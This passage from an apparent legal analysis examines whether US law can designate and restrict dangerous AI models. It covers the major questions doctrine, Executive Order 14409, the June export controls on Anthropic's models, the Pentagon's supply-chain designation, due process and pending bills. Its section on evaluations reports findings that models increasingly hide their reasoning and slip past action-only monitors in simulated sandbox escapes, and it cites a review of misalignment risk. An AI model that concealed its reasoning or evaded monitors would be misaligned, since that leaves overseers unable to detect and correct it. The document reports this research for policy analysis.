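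Suppose Congress did pass such a statute, requiring developers to withdraw any model that an international panel found to be dangerous. Its defenders could cite the trade cases, where American law depended on whether France changed its edicts or Brazil taxed American goods unfairly. But in those cases the President determined what the foreign government had done. Under this statute, the panel itself would make the finding that triggered the ban, and no American official could dismiss its members or overrule them.

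A safer statute would require the commerce secretary to consider the panel's finding within a fixed time, then adopt or reject it with published reasons. Congress could also write a particular version of the panel's list of dangerous capabilities into the statute, as long as later changes needed a new vote or a decision by an American agency. If a treaty obliged the United States to follow a finding and the secretary rejected it, other countries could protest or retaliate, but under *NRDC* an American court could not order the model's withdrawal on the basis of the panel's decision alone.

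## Can the executive designate AI models without a new statute?

The executive can designate AI models without a new statute only indirectly, and on contested legal grounds. By late 2026 no federal statute expressly let an official restrict an AI model because it was dangerous. That year the Trump administration restricted Anthropic and its models under older laws on exports and military purchasing, and OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that a presidential order needs a basis in the Constitution or in an act of Congress. Whether the older laws supply that basis depends partly on the major questions doctrine.

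### The major questions doctrine

The nondelegation doctrine limits the power that Congress may delegate, while the major questions doctrine helps courts decide whether Congress delegated a particular power at all. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it require a nationwide shift away from coal. The Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

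The doctrine split the justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" importation, among other steps. President Trump used that word to impose tariffs on goods from every trading partner. Six justices held in February that the Act did not authorise tariffs, but they did not agree on why:

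| Justices | Did the Act authorise the tariffs? | Did the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it, since ordinary reading gave the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, because the case concerned foreign affairs |

The holding settles little about emergency powers beyond tariffs. The majority reasoned that taxing differs in kind from the other actions the Act lists, such as blocking or prohibiting transactions, and it declined to define the rest of the President's authority over imports. Roberts also wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that passage, but a majority had already refused such an exemption in the student loan case, which concerned a domestic emergency. It remains unsettled whether foreign affairs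 and national security are exempt, and an administration would probably defend an AI order on those grounds.

An emergency order against an AI model would have one advantage over the tariffs, because the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But the threat must come primarily from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A hazardous model built by an American company and used by American customers would therefore fall largely outside the Act. The Act also protects trade in "informational materials", an exception federal courts relied on to block the first attempt to ban TikTok (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*).

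Gorsuch and Barrett also disagree about what the major questions doctrine is, and Del Terzo thinks the difference matters for export controls. Gorsuch ties the doctrine to the separation of powers, so a judge would ask whether the President has any constitutional power over the subject without the statute. He has none over civilian exports, but for military technology he can at least cite his role as commander in chief. A model that can write working cyberattack code doesn't fit clearly into either category. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, which makes its results harder to predict.

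### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting several security and science officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in the wider programme, but the order does not list it among those to be consulted on that decision.

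The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model meets the threshold, give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

This looks like hazard designation, since an expert agency sorts models by a dangerous capability, but the finding creates no legal duty. The order cites only the President's general authority under the Constitution and laws, and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A President can organise federal testing and invite companies to take part without new legislation. However, developers may lawfully decline, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do. IAPS, an AI policy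 think tank, called the benchmarks and the designation process "important steps toward a more systematic approach".

If Congress ever attached binding consequences to a classified threshold, developers would have no fair notice of it.

### The June export controls

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for particular dealings. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

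Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing public reporting, says that a US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

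Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but according to Mayer Brown, it had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the software. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the licence requirement covered every foreigner.

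Those facts would help a challenger under the major questions doctrine, because Roberts counted the lack of any precedent against the tariffs. A challenger could also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce lacks this power now, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The government could reply that Congress plainly authorised export controls in 2018 and that a letter to one company is minor compared with tariffs on the whole world. But a court would probably consider how far the claimed power extends as well as how the department first used it. If access to a model counts as an export, Commerce could require licences for almost any AI service with foreign customers.

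A judge could also reject the letter without relying on the doctrine, as Justice Kagan did when she rejected the tariffs. The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter.

The procedure is also in dispute. Del Terzo writes that the Act requires review by several agencies. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

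No court has resolved these points in a published ruling on the letter. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 and the 1977 Acts. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and their withdrawal may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

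Export law restricts who receives a technology and does not authorise designation for hazard as such. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing a Reuters account of the letter, reports Lutnick's stated worry that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving every American, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers.

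### OpenAI's limited release and the August framework

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements and adds that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

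The government's request to OpenAI needed no legal basis because it was only a request, which also makes it hard to challenge. Courts review an agency's action when it is final and has legal consequences, but OpenAI complied without an order. The Center argues that the company could hardly have felt free to refuse two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. A court might treat the request as an order if it found evidence of a threat behind it, but OpenAI would have to bring the case and has little reason to antagonise the officials who review its models.

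### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The administration had already designated Anthropic itself as a risk in March. The company had supplied the Pentagon under terms that barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to force it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March under two procurement statutes. Two courts then reached opposite results.

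One statute, section 3252 of the military code, defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set this designation aside (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She read the definition as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. She found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any milder measure. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating the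 contract with Anthropic wrote the four-page assessment. The day after the designation, that official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the national security reasons were a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had no power at all to order every agency to drop a supplier, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The government conceded, however, that no statute supported Hegseth's demand that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

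The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case proceeded, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but did not think this law required a bad motive.

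The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The majority still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

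TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the designation lacked an intelligible principle. The court based its ruling on other arguments, about the secretary's findings and Anthropic's constitutional rights, so the ruling does little to settle the delegation question.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

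These statutes let the Pentagon choose which suppliers to trust, but they do not cover hazards to the public. Under the September ruling, ordinary customers and civilian agencies may keep using Claude. The Pentagon also objected that Claude had too many restrictions, which is the reverse of the usual safety concern. The two rulings still offer a lesson for drafting hazard laws. A court can hold the government to a requirement of malice or sabotage, but officials have much more discretion if the law asks them only to judge what a product might do.

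### The dispute over unauthorised licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs a licensing system that Congress never authorised. It says officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The Center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the accumulation of steps, the secrecy, and the possibility of a President favouring one company over another.

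The government's case is stronger when each step is considered separately. The executive order imposes no duty, and OpenAI agreed to the request. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory behind the June letter, says the public record gives a factual basis for concerns about foreign intelligence services. On the Pentagon dispute, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

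Courts generally rule on particular actions, so the Center's cumulative argument may persuade Congress more easily than a judge. The sequence of events can still be evidence of motive in court, and Lin relied on it heavily, pointing out that the government called Anthropic a threat while negotiating with the company and later discussed working with it on Mythos.

The critics' strongest legal point concerns the June letter, because only that letter removed models from the American public, and it relied on a statute about foreigners. Commerce would have had even less legal basis for using the same law to stop a model that helped Americans make a pathogen at home, or one that its developer could no longer control. Most proposals for hazard designation are meant to address those dangers.

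Anthropic itself said, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Congress created such a process, it would have to decide whether officials could still use their older powers after failing to obtain a restriction through it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this question with an exclusivity clause.

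## What must a designated developer be able to contest?

A developer must be able to learn why an agency considers its model dangerous, answer the evidence and have a court review the outcome. Outside an emergency, it should usually get the chance to answer before the designation takes effect. These rights apply even when Congress has validly delegated the power to designate. They come from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agencies, and from whatever the designation law adds. The Act gives a firm facing an individual order little procedural protection, because it requires a trial-like hearing only where another statute calls for a decision "on the record". Congress would have to write most of the procedure itself.

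### Notice and a chance to answer

Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much procedure due process requires by weighing what a person could lose, how much additional procedure would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government. A withdrawal order can end a product that earns billions, and tests of AI models are new and disputed, so a developer has a good claim to see the test results and respond to them before the order takes effect.

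In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and argue that the meat had been sound. In 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt surface mining at once if they found an imminent danger to the public. Under that law, officials had to answer a mine owner's request for temporary relief within five days. The hypothetical Act's 48-hour deadline could also be upheld if Congress guaranteed a hearing within days of the order.

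Due process also protects an existing entitlement better than a hope of getting one, so a company ordered to withdraw a model on sale has a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission to release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due process risk to a licensing scheme negligible, but advise regulators to spell out what a laboratory is entitled to and from when.

Classified evidence is harder to contest. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm sites near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could withhold the classified evidence. A designation could therefore rest partly on classified test results that the developer cannot see.

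Unlike the voluntary benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, a binding limit that was classified would deny developers fair notice. The government could notify developers with security-cleared staff by telling those staff the limit, but smaller competitors would still not know it, and outside laboratories could not check the result.

A developer need not defy an order to challenge it, unless a statute postpones review, as the temporary drug-listing law did. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously let an Idaho couple sue over an order to restore a wetland rather than wait while potential fines mounted. Suing does not suspend an order unless a judge agrees to suspend it, and in April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

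### What the court reviews

A judge looks at three parts of a designation with different degrees of deference:

| What the judge checks | How closely | Example under the invented Act |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the statute | Decides it afresh | Does a biology undergraduate count as a person "without scientific training"? |
| The technical finding | Defers heavily | Did Model B raise novices' success in the laboratory? |
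| The reasoning | Defers, but only if the agency explains itself | Did the Board consider the developer's safeguards? |

From 1984 until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". A judge may still learn from an agency's reading, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

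Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case a judge determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. So if the Act told the Board to define "substantial help" by regulation, a court would ask only whether the Board's definition stayed within the limits Congress set. If the Act didn't say who defines the phrase, judges would decide what it means, and the Board might test models against its own definition for a year and then learn that the definition was wrong.

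Technical findings get much more protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment, although this was uncertain. Justice O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). She wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The Commission had also used conservative estimates and disclosed the scientific uncertainty, according to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*.

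An AI institute would want the same deference, and would probably get it for tests run by its own specialists. But that deference depends on expertise, so a judge would have much less reason to defer if the commerce secretary overruled the specialists and designated a model they had cleared. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic gives some idea of the likely reaction, since she objected that the official negotiating with the company had written the risk assessment.

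An agency must give adequate reasons even for a finding that courts defer to. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained how it got from the evidence to its decision.

### How MetLife overturned its designation

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators. By a two-thirds vote that includes its chair, the Council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider, including how much the company has borrowed and how closely it is tied to other large firms.

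The insurer MetLife went through an extensive process before it was designated. Collyer (2016) recounts in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review, after two preliminary stages that the Council had kept secret even from the company. Over the next year, Council staff met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from them. The Council proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November, and voted 9–1 in December to designate. The Council gave MetLife an explanation of about 300 pages.

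Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, rejected MetLife's claim that its large foreign business meant the law did not apply to it, but she rescinded the designation for three reasons.

One was that the Council had abandoned its own test. Its 2012 guidance used some factors to measure how much harm a company's distress would do, and others, such as borrowing, to measure how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council used all of them to measure harm and never asked how likely distress was. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the Council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed.

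Collyer also found that the Council had not shown serious economic damage, as its guidance required. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," she wrote. The Council had added up what others had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security whose holders "could sustain losses". It refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, and it never estimated what anyone would lose or how the losses would destabilise markets.

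Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company said that billions of dollars in new regulatory costs could make it weaker, and the Council never answered the point in court. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court faulted the agency for ignoring costs when it decided whether regulating power plants was "appropriate". This part of the ruling is the most debatable, because under the financial law the Council must consider other "risk-related" factors that it deems appropriate, and a company's compliance costs are not obviously a risk. Nearby provisions of the same law require an analysis of costs, which suggests that Congress would have required one here if it had wanted one.

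No higher court settled the matter. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Council dropped its appeal after the change of administration, and it also released the other three companies it had designated. MetLife was the last firm it designated (American Banker, *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*).

The Council's rules have since changed with the presidency. Guidance from 2019 required it to assess how likely a company was to become distressed, and to designate the company only if the benefits justified the costs. The 2023 guidance removed both requirements. A proposal published in March (Federal Register, 2026) would restore them, require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, and identify steps that a company or its regulators could take to avoid designation. The Council still has its full statutory power, but by early 2026 it had not designated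 a company for more than eleven years.

An AI board could easily repeat the Council's mistake. Suppose it said in its guidance that it would assess how likely people were to misuse a model, and then designated Model B because misuse would be catastrophic. It would have assessed severity but not likelihood. Testing methods for AI also change quickly, so the board would often have good reason to depart from its guidance, and each time it would have to acknowledge and explain the change. Keeping the guidance vague would avoid this problem, but developers would then know less about what the law requires.

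The process was also slow. The Council took 17 months from notice to designation, and the court ruled more than a year after that. A frontier model could have several successors by then. A short emergency suspension would cover the gap only if Congress also set deadlines for the hearing and the court.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) compares two recent decisions that apply this guarantee to agency fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are a form of punishment, which common-law courts used to impose, and that the SEC's claim closely resembled a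 common-law claim for fraud. The SEC could also collect the penalties directly, for instance by garnishing wages.

In June 2026 the Court upheld, by eight votes to one, penalties that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed without a jury. The FCC had ordered four mobile carriers to pay nearly $200 million in total for failing to protect their customers' location data. The difference was that no carrier had to pay until the Justice Department sued and won before a jury, which would not have to defer to the FCC's findings. Until then, no interest accrued, and the FCC could not hold the unpaid order against the carrier in other proceedings.

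An order to withdraw a model is closer to an injunction than to a fine. Judges have traditionally granted injunctions without juries, so the right to a jury probably applies only to money penalties. Congress could require the government to sue for those penalties, as the FRONTIER Act would, or copy the FCC's procedure.

The government might argue that it needs neither a jury nor a federal court to fine a developer. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created new duties by statute, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model looks just as new, although a developer's lawyers would compare it to common-law rules on negligence and public nuisance.

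If Congress copied the FCC's procedure, jurors with no scientific training might have to decide whether a model could help someone build a pathogen, because the agency's factual findings would have no force at trial. Congress could try to avoid this by making it an offence to disobey a final order and leaving the order's validity to an appeals court. It is unsettled whether the Seventh Amendment permits that division.

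### Is releasing a model speech?

A developer could also argue that a designation violates the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that the program's source code was speech.

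Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train models, since engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They expect less protection for weights, which are up to trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the appeals court in Bernstein's case refused to protect it. But the court seems to have left that question open, and its decision does not bind other courts.

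Users may have a better argument than the developer. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda, and withdrawing a chatbot stops millions from reading its answers. Mark and Scher accept that text a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech.

The government's main reply is that it may regulate what software does even if the software also expresses ideas. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, on roughly that ground. The argument works well for a model that can break into a hospital's computers by itself. It works less well for the invented Act, since a model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous because of the information in its answers. For that kind of model, the government would probably cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision upholding a ban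 on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations.

Mark and Scher think that licensing the release of models would probably survive a free speech challenge, because an administrative process can include safeguards for the developer. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Fast court review would therefore make an AI law safer on both speech and due process grounds. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

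### Could present AI evaluations support a finding?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) came close to testing the invented Act's trigger. In this randomised trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A Board that had designated those models would have had trouble defending its finding. But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Waiting for evidence of this quality would usually leave a Board judging outdated models. Written tests are quicker, but a Board that relied on them would have to explain why a high score predicts success at a laboratory bench.

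Evidence about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is weaker still. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

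The legal effect of an assessment like METR's depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the Board bears it, as agencies normally do, a failure to rule out danger doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the developer wins. If Congress shifts the burden to developers, the same failure would justify keeping the model off the market. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In most due process cases over secret evidence, the government holds that evidence, but here the developer may, so the law would need to let the Board demand it.

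A clean test result may also mean less over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions. It found that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

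These results make it easier to prove that a model can do something dangerous than to prove that it cannot or will not. If testers have recorded a model writing a working cyberattack, they can run the test again in front of the developer's experts. The developer can still dispute how the test was set up and whether the model's safeguards would have stopped an ordinary user. The developer has much less to check in a forecast that a model will one day deceive its operators, and a court applying *MetLife* would want to see how the Board got from its tests to the prediction. *Baltimore Gas* would help a Board that stated its uncertainty.

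The developer's most useful right may therefore be access to the tests, including the prompts, the settings and the complete records of what the model did. Testers will resist, because a developer that knows the prompts can train its next model to pass. Congress could let the developer's experts examine the tests under a court secrecy order, and require the Board to replace any prompts it disclosed.

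## Could the US AI institute designate models under the bills now before Congress?

None of the main bills before Congress in late 2026 would give CAISI the power to designate a model. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a cabinet secretary restrict a model, and CAISI's scientists could at most supply evidence. A Senate bill would require the Energy Department to test every frontier model, but a bad result would not stop a release.

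### CAISI without a statute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, though no federal law required it.

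A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so a CAISI announcement that Model B was hazardous would bind nobody, and the developer could keep selling the model without penalty. The developer would probably also fail if it sued CAISI over lost customers, because courts generally review only agency actions that have legal consequences. An official with some other power, such as Lutnick under the export laws, could cite the announcement as evidence for an order, but the order's legal authority would come from that other law.

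In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act that would have written CAISI into law. It would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The commerce secretary would have appointed the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would have evaluated models and written voluntary guidelines, but it would have had no power to restrict a model.

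The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the July bill as part of the same project, but the bill does not mention CAISI. The secretary could still assign the work to CAISI's staff.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) |
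|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary | Energy secretary, who only runs the tests |
| Trigger | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Determination that a covered incident has occurred | Training above 10^26 operations |
| Consequence | Suspension or restriction of the model | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | No release unless the developer takes part in testing |
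| Penalty | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day |

### The trigger in the FRONTIER Act

The bill introduced in the House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve the model doing one of these things:

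- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

In *Touby*, the Supreme Court upheld a drug law in which Congress did not define "imminent hazard to the public safety". Here Congress would specify how bad the incident must be and how the model must contribute to it. A court applying the intelligible principle test would very probably uphold this trigger, even though wilful violations carry prison terms.

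The definition also settles what help the comparison group in an experiment should have, which the invented Act left to its Board. Information does not count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Testers would therefore compare novices who have the model with novices who have the internet but no chatbot.

A developer could not avoid designation by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own models in June. But the weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the developer could argue that a rival's freely downloadable model makes the help public. The bill does not let the secretary define these terms by regulation, so judges would have to resolve the conflict.

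The definition does not say how likely an incident must be. If testers estimated that Model B had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to such an incident, the secretary would decide whether that risk was "material", much as Justice Stevens let OSHA decide which risks from benzene were significant. Existing law allows this, but judges who think Congress must settle important questions itself would object that it had let the secretary decide how much risk is acceptable.

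The secretary also does not have to weigh a model's benefits, although the private verifiers that the bill would license must. A model could therefore satisfy its verifier because its medical uses outweigh its risks, and still meet the trigger for suspension.

"Imminent" is the weakest word in the trigger. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk is a chance of harm, and it can be present long before the harm occurs. Model B's one-in-1,000 yearly risk is present today, even if nobody dies for decades. Read literally, the definition would let the secretary suspend any model that poses a material risk.

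Courts usually follow a statute's definitions, but they sometimes narrow a broad definition to fit the term's ordinary meaning. The Supreme Court did this in 2014, after prosecutors charged a woman with using a "chemical weapon" because she had spread irritants on a former friend's doorknob. A loose definition is a bigger problem for due process than for delegation. Requiring a finding of material risk gives the secretary enough guidance, but only a real emergency justifies the short procedure that follows. Congress could limit that procedure to emergencies by requiring a finding that the harm is likely within a stated period, such as 90 days.

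### From provisional order to final order

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination:

1. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the secretary explains in writing that the risk is too imminent for that.
2. The secretary serves the order, which takes effect at once.
3. Within 10 days, the developer may apply for a hearing. The secretary must then disclose all the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the application.
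4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
5. Before it lapses, the secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. This lasts 90 days, and the secretary may renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.

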